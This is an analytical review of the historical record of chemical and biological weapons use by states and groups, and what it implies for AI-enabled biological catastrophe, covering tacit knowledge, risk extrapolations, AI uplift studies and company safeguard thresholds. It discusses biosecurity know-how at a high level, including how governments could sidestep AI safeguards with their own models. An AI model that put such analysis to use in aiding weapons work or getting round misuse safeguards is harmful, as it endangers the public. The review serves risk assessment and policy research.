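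Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that hidden programmes restrict the sharing of knowledge more than open ones, and that small state programmes and terrorist groups face the same limits as large programmes. The roundtable's reviewers give examples of these limits. Soviet staff sometimes faked results, Iraq replaced scientists with ruling party loyalists, and Aum lost practical know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid detection.

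This theory explains why germ programmes produced disappointing results, but it explains the overall death toll less well, because most victims died from gas, which depends less on such skills. The theory also shows that governments are not especially good at developing germ weapons. After almost three decades, the United States still had none that met its armed forces' needs.

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who largely agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, objects in the same roundtable that she never defines what counts as success. An army wants a weapon with predictable effects that spares its own troops, while someone who only wants to kill civilians could accept much less. Hymans argues that the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. That number is doubtful, because the spores did drift over part of the city. But his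 objection about standards is sound, because the interviews measure how long it took to satisfy an army, and a terrorist group might need less time.

### Whether biology is becoming easier

Critics of the tacit knowledge argument say that better tools are removing the need for such knowledge. Laboratories can now buy ready-made kits and order synthetic DNA, and some companies run experiments for remote customers. The political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye wrote in 2009 that synthetic biology, which tries to make living things easier to engineer, included a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate that about 30,000 people worldwide had the skills for basic virus assembly in 2022.

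Jefferson and colleagues reply that new methods move the difficulty instead of removing it. They compare biology to aviation, where standard parts have not enabled the general public to build and fly airliners. They also cite studies of iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer microbes, which found that professors guide the teams closely and that students who already know biology still do most of the laboratory work. In an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly argues that new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve.

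The two sides also disagree about the cost of making DNA. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a 2009 source for the claim that it halves every 15 months, whereas Jefferson and colleagues reported in 2014 that it had barely changed since 2008. The later observation is better evidence for those years but weak evidence about current prices, and whatever the price, ordering DNA is only an early step in making a biological weapon.

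*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes a dilemma for synthetic biologists. If hands-on skill still matters as much as Vogel found, their field has not become the simple engineering that some of them promised. If it does become that simple, outsiders will find dangerous work easier too. Both could be partly true, since a kit can make one step routine while the rest of the project remains difficult. It is unsettled whether AI changes this. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that laboratory studies still find hands-on skill a substantial barrier, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI can already supply some kinds of it.

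### What START found about attackers' abilities

START's data support the view that few non-state attackers have the necessary skills. Binder concludes that these attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills or experience, and that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely uncommon and limited to criminal cases involving insiders. Only 28 of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks since 1990 used a biological agent, and every biological case START has recorded since 2011 involved a toxin. Toxins do not spread from person to person, so even a successful attack would not start an epidemic.

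The evidence on individuals is thinner than that conclusion suggests. START's database records the education of only 148 of its 541 attackers. Of those 148, 54 had done some postgraduate study, and medicine and pharmacy were the most common fields. These figures may overstate the typical attacker's education, because journalists are more likely to mention a degree than the lack of one. They are also compatible with the conclusion about skill, since Aum's doctor and virologist had good degrees too.

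At least 122 of the 284 attacks, or 43 per cent, took place during an active insurgency, in countries including Iraq, Afghanistan, Cambodia and Sri Lanka. Aum produced a surge in attacks in the early 1990s, and two insurgent groups produced the other main surges, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Binder finds that insurgents have used chemical weapons with growing sophistication over the past 40 years but have shown only slight, exploratory interest in germ weapons. The groups with the most money and space have therefore barely tested how hard it is for a non-state actor to make and use germ weapons. Binder attributes their low effort to limited technical resources, and adds that they may also have judged other weapons more useful.

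### What has restrained governments

Fear of retaliation fits the record of state use better than any other restraint. Since 1918, governments have used these weapons almost entirely against opponents who had little or no ability to reply in kind. The clearest sign is that Japan and Iraq treated their weaker and stronger enemies differently, though those enemies differed in more than their ability to retaliate.

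Commanders also had reason to worry about their own troops after losses such as those at Loos and in Zhejiang. In the introduction to *Toxic Terror*, Tucker reports that early American developers preferred non-contagious diseases because their effects would be easier to control. Soviet planners prepared contagious ones for distant targets, believing the epidemic would not spread back to them. Neither country used its weapons in war, so this belief was never tested.

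Law is a weaker restraint, since Italy and the Soviet Union both broke treaties they had joined. But several of the roundtable's contributors credit the 1972 convention with forcing programmes into secrecy, which made them slower and less productive. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in the same roundtable that inspections would have a stronger effect. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published essays proposing that governments make programmes harder to hide, trace attacks more reliably and agree on consequences for the attacker. These proposals assume that states care about being caught. Iraq and Assad's government both denied their attacks, which partly supports that assumption, but they also kept making them.

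A government that uses these weapons to kill one person deniably runs little risk of retaliation or of harming its own side. Hymans points out that South Africa's programme, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts as a failure, did make the assassination weapons its leaders mainly wanted, and that death squads used them extensively.

### What has restrained groups

Most violent groups have had easier ways to kill. In the roundtable, Egert, a former weapons designer, argues that terrorists weigh time and cost differently from states, and have little reason to spend years on a secret weapon that may not work when explosives can kill on a chosen date. Binder found 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, at least 12 of which led to a later plot with conventional weapons. In Britain, for example, a couple who had first planned to use ricin turned to making a bomb in 2016. Binder thinks that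 many successful bombers may have considered poison first without anyone finding out.

Some groups have also held back because they want public support. Tucker argues that political groups usually see mass killing as counterproductive because it can kill their own supporters, lose them sympathy and provoke a crackdown that destroys them. Members who object may also become informers. Tucker's reasoning about mass killing is persuasive, but the further claim that groups with concrete political aims have not sought chemical or biological weapons is too strong. START links 126 events to ethnic or nationalist groups, 56 of which were attacks. Many of these groups were fighting a war, and gassing soldiers loses them less sympathy than gassing civilians.

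Some groups want to kill indiscriminately. Osama bin Laden said in the late 1990s that it was no crime to try to obtain such weapons, and he considered any American taxpayer a legitimate target. Governments may even have encouraged al-Qaeda's interest by voicing their fears. Its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group considered germ weapons because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by saying how easy they were to make.

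Police stopped some of the other plots. More than half of the events in START's main database never became attacks, and Binder finds that surges and declines in failed plots seem to match periods of tougher enforcement. The effect of enforcement on total deaths is less clear, because a plotter who gives up on poison may choose a bomb instead. Binder notes that a government might therefore decide not to push plotters away from chemical or biological weapons.

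### Lack of ability or lack of desire

If groups have killed few people because they lacked ability, anything that spreads skill should raise the death toll. If most of them lacked the desire, wider skill would change little until another group like Aum appeared. Finding such groups early would then be the most useful precaution, and controls on laboratories and materials would matter less.

The best evidence that groups lacked the ability to kill on a large scale comes from the few that clearly wanted to. Aum failed in ten germ attacks. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, found that al-Qaeda's effort in Afghanistan had apparently not reached laboratory work when American forces arrived. The 12 plots that switched to conventional weapons also suggest a lack of ability, since the plotters still wanted to attack, but they may have switched because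 a bomb was more convenient.

Lack of desire explains why there have been so few serious attempts. Leitenberg's survey, which runs from the start of the twentieth century to 2005, treats Aum and al-Qaeda as the two most serious efforts to make germ weapons. START's 12 deadliest lone criminals killed an average of about 17 people each, more than Aum killed on the Tokyo subway, though only one is known to have had an advanced education. Poisoning people over months takes less skill than attacking a crowd, so these cases are weak evidence about attacks on thousands. But they do show that many people have long been able to kill a dozen others with poison and never tried.

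The same reasoning applies to germs. An estimated 30,000 people have basic virus skills, and if a large share of them had wanted to start an epidemic, somebody would probably have tried by now. This may not hold in the future if people can gain those skills without years of laboratory training, because those who go through the training may be unusually unlikely to want mass murder.

Lack of desire and the convenience of bombs seem to have done more than lack of ability to prevent chemical attacks that kill dozens. For germ attacks that could kill thousands, lack of ability has been a real barrier, though the evidence comes mainly from two groups. Lack of desire also restrains those who have the ability, as the Soviet Union's unused stocks show.

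If more groups become able to cause an epidemic, the risk rises even if the desire to cause one stays rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one violent group in a hundred wants to cause an epidemic, that one in a hundred could do it, and that the two traits are unrelated. Then one group in 10,000 has both. If the ability became ten times more common, one in 1,000 would have both. In practice the traits may be related, since the fanaticism that makes a group want mass death can also make it bad at science, as it did in Aum. This obstacle is much smaller for insiders, whose jobs give them the skill and the material before they form any wish to use them.

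## What the record can and cannot say about AI-enabled catastrophe

States have caused about 97 per cent of the recorded deaths from chemical and biological weapons since 1915, and more if the Nazi gas chambers count. The simplest forecast is that states will also cause most of the harm once attackers can use AI. Several people who study AI and biology expect the opposite and worry most about lone attackers and small groups. The record cannot settle this disagreement, because no past attack came close to a global catastrophe, and the deadliest ones worked differently from the epidemics these researchers fear.

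### What the simple forecast assumes

The forecast assumes people will die in much the same ways as before. Most victims of states were prisoners gassed in closed rooms, or soldiers and villagers without masks. Gas kills only the people it reaches, so a larger toll requires more gas or more captives. The gas chambers killed about 2.5 million people over several years, one-fortieth of the toll of a global catastrophe.

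Infectious disease can kill far more people than gas. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* puts deaths at more than 50 million for the 1918 influenza and perhaps 500 million for smallpox in the twentieth century. But states have had little success using epidemics as weapons, as Japan's losses in Zhejiang showed. A government that drops gas on a rebel town can keep its own people away, but it could not count on keeping them safe from a pandemic. The long list of state gas attacks is therefore weak evidence about who would start a pandemic.

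The forecast also assumes that states will keep their lead in ability. The paper *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological attack as steps that an attacker must complete in sequence. In its model, if there are many steps, a successful attack most likely comes from one of the few powerful actors rather than one of the many weak ones. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

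In an invented example, a state that completes each step nine times in ten has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten steps. A thousand small groups that each complete a step three times in ten would average 0.006 successes between them. With five steps, the state's chance rises to 59 per cent, but the groups now average more than two successes. If AI removes steps, small groups could therefore become the main danger, even though states did most of the harm for a century. The example assumes that all thousand groups try, but most violent groups never have.

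According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, senior members of the Bush administration were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq before September 2001 that they discounted al-Qaeda. Later forecasts of mass-casualty terrorism with chemical and biological weapons overestimated the threat from non-state actors.

No chemical or biological attack has killed 100 million people in the 111 years since Ypres. If the chance of such an attack had been 2.7 per cent every year, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of going that long without one, so a past risk much above that level is hard to believe. But at 1 per cent a year, 111 years would still pass without one about a third of the time, so we cannot use the record to tell a 1 per cent annual risk from one in a million. Nor can we use it to tell whether states or non-state actors posed the greater risk of catastrophe,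 because neither has caused one.

### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie tried to make up for the missing data by extrapolating from smaller attacks and wars. They used a power law, in which events become rarer by the same factor each time their size grows tenfold.

One estimate of the risk of human extinction from chemical and biological terrorism assumes that the chance of an attack killing more than N people is N to the power −0.5. Each tenfold increase in N therefore makes such an attack about three times as rare, and the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is about one in 71,000. The estimate also assumes that there is one attack a year and that one in ten attacks of that size would lead to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk of about 1.4 in a million.

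They used an exponent of −0.41 for war, based on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. With that exponent, about one war in 10,000 kills more than 5 billion people. They assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would be responsible for the deaths in a tenth of wars that large, and that a tenth of those wars would end in extinction. This gives a yearly risk of 0.5 in a million, so terrorism appears nearly three times as dangerous as biological war.

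That ranking depends on a small difference between the exponents. The table changes only the exponent for terrorism.

| Exponent for terrorism | Chance that one attack kills over 5 billion | Extinction risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1 in 810 | 120 in a million |
| −0.5, the 2017 choice | 1 in 71,000 | 1.4 in a million |
| −0.6 | 1 in 660,000 | 0.15 in a million |
| −0.7 | 1 in 6.2 million | 0.016 in a million |

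With an exponent of −0.6, biological war is more than three times as dangerous as terrorism. The order of the two changes at about −0.54. The order also depends on the exponent for a global catastrophe, an attack that kills more than 100 million people. With the 2017 exponents, the yearly risk of such an attack is about 100 in a million from terrorism and 26 in a million from biological war. With −0.6, the risk from terrorism falls to 16 in a million.

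Nobody knows the exponent for terrorism well enough to choose between these rows. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) reports a value matching −0.5, based on only 19 chemical and biological attacks since 1968. The standard error is 0.2, so the table's whole range lies within one standard error of that estimate. The extinction risk at one end of the table is more than 7,000 times the risk at the other.

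The 19 attacks are also an awkward basis for estimating deaths, because Clauset and colleagues counted deaths and injuries together, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied the result to deaths alone. The attacks killed or injured about 5,200 people, 5,012 of them in the Tokyo subway attack. Clauset and colleagues warned that the Tokyo figure was too high, and doctors classed only 1,038 of the patients as moderately ill or worse. Using about 1,050 casualties for Tokyo would move the exponent only slightly, to about −0.52, but that change alone would cut the estimated extinction risk by about a third.

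START's newer database allows a rough check, as it contains 159 non-state attacks that appear to have injured someone. With an exponent of −0.5, about five of them should have harmed more than 1,000 people; with −0.6, two or three should have. Only the Tokyo attack clearly did, although counting the smoke from Iraq's burning sulphur plant would make two. This favours the steeper exponent and the view that war is the greater danger, but one or two events are too few for much confidence.

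The assumption of one attack a year probably also exaggerates the risk from terrorism. It comes from lists that include hoaxes, threats and attacks that hurt nobody, whereas Clauset and colleagues used only attacks that harmed someone. One of those lists has 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. Counting only deadly attacks would divide the terrorism figure by about 40. The war figure is also weak because it relies on a guess that biological weapons account for one-tenth of the total. Millett and Snyder-Beattie justify that share by noting that governments used or developed biological weapons during both world wars and the Cold War, but those weapons caused very few of the deaths in those conflicts.

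Extrapolation also cannot show that an attack on this scale is possible. The largest of the 19 attacks harmed about 5,000 people by the highest count, and the calculation extends the pattern to an event a million times larger. The Tokyo attack used a nerve agent, whose effects end when it disperses, whereas an epidemic may die out after a few cases or spread around the world. The pattern rests largely on one gas attack, so it gives little reason to expect epidemics to follow it.

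Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their numbers rough first guesses and point out that past data leave out the technology they worry about most. They also argue that doubts about the method should make people worry more about a very low estimate. The argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the method is badly wrong, and that the true yearly risk in that case is one in 1,000. That possibility adds one in a million to the yearly risk, about as much as the original estimate. But this reasoning applies to both states and non-state actors, so it does not help to rank them.

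Other methods give much higher figures than the two power-law estimates, which add up to about one in 5,000 over a century. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 at 2 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in 30 chance that by 2100 engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) finds little argument for Ord's number and thinks that even the power-law estimates lack credible support.

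Better methods may take time to develop. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that researchers have become good at describing how AI could lead to disaster but have few ways to assign those scenarios probabilities or compare their importance. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident by listing the ways the parts may fail, but nobody has a comparable list for AI systems that can do almost any intellectual task.

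### Estimates that put non-state attackers first

One biosecurity specialist's published breakdown reverses the historical shares, with most of the risk coming from non-state attackers. It covers biological catastrophes that kill a substantial fraction of humanity and excludes AI systems that act on their own. Non-state attackers account for 65 to 95 per cent of the risk, state weapons programmes for 5 to 25 per cent, and accidents by well-meaning scientists for 1 to 10 per cent. The central guess for states is about 15 per cent, but more than four-fifths of that comes from accidental or unauthorised releases, so deliberate attacks by governments make up less than 3 per cent of the total.

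The record supports one part of this breakdown. The Soviet programme killed dozens of people by accident and, as far as anyone has shown, none in an attack. The large non-state share is harder to support, because it depends on the belief that many people would cause a catastrophe if they could. The breakdown attributes the small toll of past bioterrorism mainly to a lack of technology, but lack of interest also explains much of it. The breakdown is also openly based on intuition, and it comes with the caveat that a government might release a contagious agent during a crisis in which it also used nuclear weapons.

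Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI could change who attacks. He thinks people able to cause an epidemic rarely want to, because they are probably highly trained biologists with good careers and a lot to lose. But AI could give a disturbed person without training the abilities of an expert. With millions of people able to attack over several years, he sees a serious risk of a major attack that could cause millions of casualties or more.

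He says that past attackers such as Aum Shinrikyo and Bruce Ivins did not use contagious agents because they were unable to make or obtain them. That may be true of Aum, but the anthrax letters are not evidence that it was true of Ivins, since none of the motives psychiatrists attributed to him required an epidemic.

Amodei accepts that the best objection concerns motive. A biological attack could infect the attacker, would be hard to aim at chosen victims, and would take months of patience, which most disturbed people lack. He does not expect attacks as soon as they become possible, and thinks wide access to AI may never give the ability to someone who has the motive. He considers this too weak a protection to rely on, because an attack would take only one person with both.

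*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates one part of this danger, the risk from individuals or very small groups that try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model multiplies estimates of how many people have the skill, how many would try, how many the police would stop, how often an attack would become an epidemic and how many people would then die. Righetti compares the present with a future in which AI lets an extra tenth of people with science or engineering degrees do the laboratory work and also helps to plan the attack.

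| | Without the AI help | With the AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers' median | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers' median | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers were six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records. All these numbers have wide ranges. Righetti's own range for the yearly chance with AI help runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, and its lower end equals his central estimate without AI help. The table assumes that nobody adds further safeguards.

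In Righetti's model, AI raises the number of people who could engineer a virus elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the people whom AI makes capable are less likely to try than trained biologists. Amodei assumes nearly the opposite, that training and a good career make people less likely to attack. We can hardly use the record to decide between them, because the level of education is known for only a small share of START's attackers, and almost none of them tried to start an epidemic.

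The record cannot confirm Righetti's totals either. If the chance of such an epidemic were 0.15 per cent a year, we would expect none in 35 years, and even at 1 per cent a year the chance of seeing none would be about 70 per cent. The 2,000 expected deaths a year are more than a hundred times the average annual toll that START has recorded for non-state attacks since 1990, so almost all of the estimated harm comes from a kind of event that has never happened.

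The estimates also do not show that lone attackers are more dangerous than states, because Righetti leaves attacks by states, and attacks with non-contagious agents such as anthrax, for separate analysis. His median epidemic kills 2.5 million people, with an upper estimate of 10 million. That would be a disaster unlike anything in this record, but well short of a global catastrophe.

### How much expertise Aum had

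Writers on AI and terrorism often use Aum as an example, but they disagree about how skilled it was. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, attributes "limited expertise" to the cult, which would make its attacks evidence of how much harm amateurs can do. Amodei calls it a skilled organisation, and Ord, quoted by Thorstad, writes that some members had advanced skills in chemistry and biology.

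The description "limited expertise" fits Aum's germ programme but not its chemical programme, whose trained staff made working nerve agents. The subway attack is therefore poor evidence of what an untrained person could do, with or without AI.

AI might have solved one of Aum's problems by giving it an adviser it could consult in secret, although a company monitoring its users might have noticed the questions. Better advice would not have stopped Aum's leaders from exaggerating their progress to Asahara.

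Some writers also use Aum as evidence that a capable group may want to kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that it sought biological weapons in order to cause extinction, and Ord writes that it wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad calls Ord's claim false. Asahara's later teaching that only members would survive supports Thorstad, although it would still have meant killing nearly everyone. The difference affects the choice of weapon, because people who expect to survive have a reason to avoid a disease they can't control. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 paper names two other groups, the Gaia Liberation Front and R.I.S.E., whose stated aims were to end the human species or destroy most of it, and adds that non-state groups have so far lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe.

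### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

Almost all the attacks in the record happened before capable AI models existed, so the best evidence on uplift comes from experiments. In a typical study, one group of volunteers works with an AI model and another has only the internet. Researchers usually test harmless tasks that resemble parts of weapons work, because the real work could break national laws or the weapons treaties.

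*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and concluded that the AI models of the time did not pose an immediate risk. It also found that much of the literature was speculative or used immature methods. The first controlled studies found either no benefit from AI or a small one that could usually have been due to chance.

Newer results are less reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent Anthropic study in which models without safeguards helped substantially more than the internet alone. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. In another study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments, which is a form of tacit knowledge.

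The older studies are now weaker evidence because they had few participants, some of them unrepresentative, and tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. But the newer studies do not show that a beginner could carry out a whole project. They test separate parts of the work, and diagnosing a problem in an experiment is easier to test than doing the experiment by hand. Bengio and colleagues call the real-world evidence mixed and want larger studies to confirm the recent results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had paid for one, but its results were not available when Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026.

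Some researchers think safety assessments have relied too much on the idea of tacit knowledge. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a RAND paper, challenges its importance partly through the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can learn difficult skills without an organisation. But it concerns chemistry, and Aum also succeeded with chemicals but failed with biological weapons. The Norwegian attacker also killed far more people with guns than with the bomb, which supports the view that violent people usually have easier methods.

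Lack of skill is only one obstacle. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still expect novices to have serious trouble getting equipment and controlled materials and carrying out complex procedures. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni asks how likely it is that an angry loner without a degree could safely handle a dangerous agent, take it to a public place and release it, all without telling anyone. AI may help with some of these tasks, but past failed plots suggest that at each one the attacker may give up or attract attention.

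Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that well-informed people still disagree about the danger because nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled biological attack. Amodei says people have used AI in other kinds of attack. The lack of a biological case is weak evidence of safety, because capable models have been available for only a few years and past biological attacks took years to prepare.

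### What AI could do for governments and organised groups

An AI model that helps a beginner may help an expert too. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or enables people who know very little to carry out attacks. If it mainly helps skilled attackers, states would benefit most, because they already have trained staff, laboratories and materials. Public evidence on this is scarce, and governments keep secret much of what they know about each other's use of AI. Outside researchers can measure how much AI helps volunteers, but not how much it helps a foreign weapons laboratory.

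AI could also make a state programme easier to hide. Snyder-Beattie told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that many people in the Soviet programme did not know they were working on weapons. A government that could replace some of its scientists with AI would need to trust fewer people with the secret. This is speculation, but outsiders learned the size of the Soviet programme largely from defectors.

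The largest killings in the record, in the Nazi gas chambers, depended on police, railway workers and guards who obeyed. Amodei argues that autocracies have always depended on people to carry out orders, and that people often have limits to their cruelty. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that restraint. He worries more about powerful actors using AI to take or keep control than about terrorists using it to cause destruction. His ranking fits the record, because most of the victims were killed by governments that already controlled them. Such a government could kill on a very large scale without any new chemical or biological weapon.

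In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a TIME article, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI companies and their advisers concentrate too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglect states and terrorist groups. They also criticise the focus on pandemics. Chemical weapons involve different technical steps, so testing whether AI helps with viruses reveals little about whether it helps with nerve agents. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that researchers have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones.

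The record supports this criticism for ordinary attacks. Chemicals caused nearly all the deaths from attacks by both states and non-state actors, and insurgents with territory and money, such as the Islamic State, developed chemical weapons further than most terrorist cells did. The case for concentrating on pandemics is that one could kill far more people than any chemical attack. Someone trying to prevent the next attack should therefore pay more attention to chemicals and organised groups than someone trying to prevent a global catastrophe. Hersman and Nelson offer a reason to work on both, since a person who asks AI about a chemical attack today may plan a biological one later.

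### The attackers that AI companies prepare for

The safety frameworks of the main AI companies focus first on misuse by beginners. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models because of their possible chemical or biological capabilities. OpenAI's framework that year set its first threshold at meaningful help for novices with a basic technical background, and Anthropic's at significant help for people with roughly an undergraduate science education. Google DeepMind's referred to attackers with low to medium resources. Anthropic also had a higher threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. People with little training have caused a tiny share of past deaths, so these priorities make more sense as a judgement about where a company's safeguards can have an effect than as a reflection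 of the record. A company can refuse to help a customer and watch for suspicious questions, but a government can avoid those safeguards by training its own model or adapting one that anyone can download.

*The Four Pillars*, by Snyder-Beattie, who now leads biosecurity work at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, recommends measures such as protective equipment and making indoor spaces safer during an epidemic. These would help whether a state, a cult or an accident had started the epidemic, so they do not depend on predicting which is most likely. They would do much less to protect prisoners from a government that gassed them.
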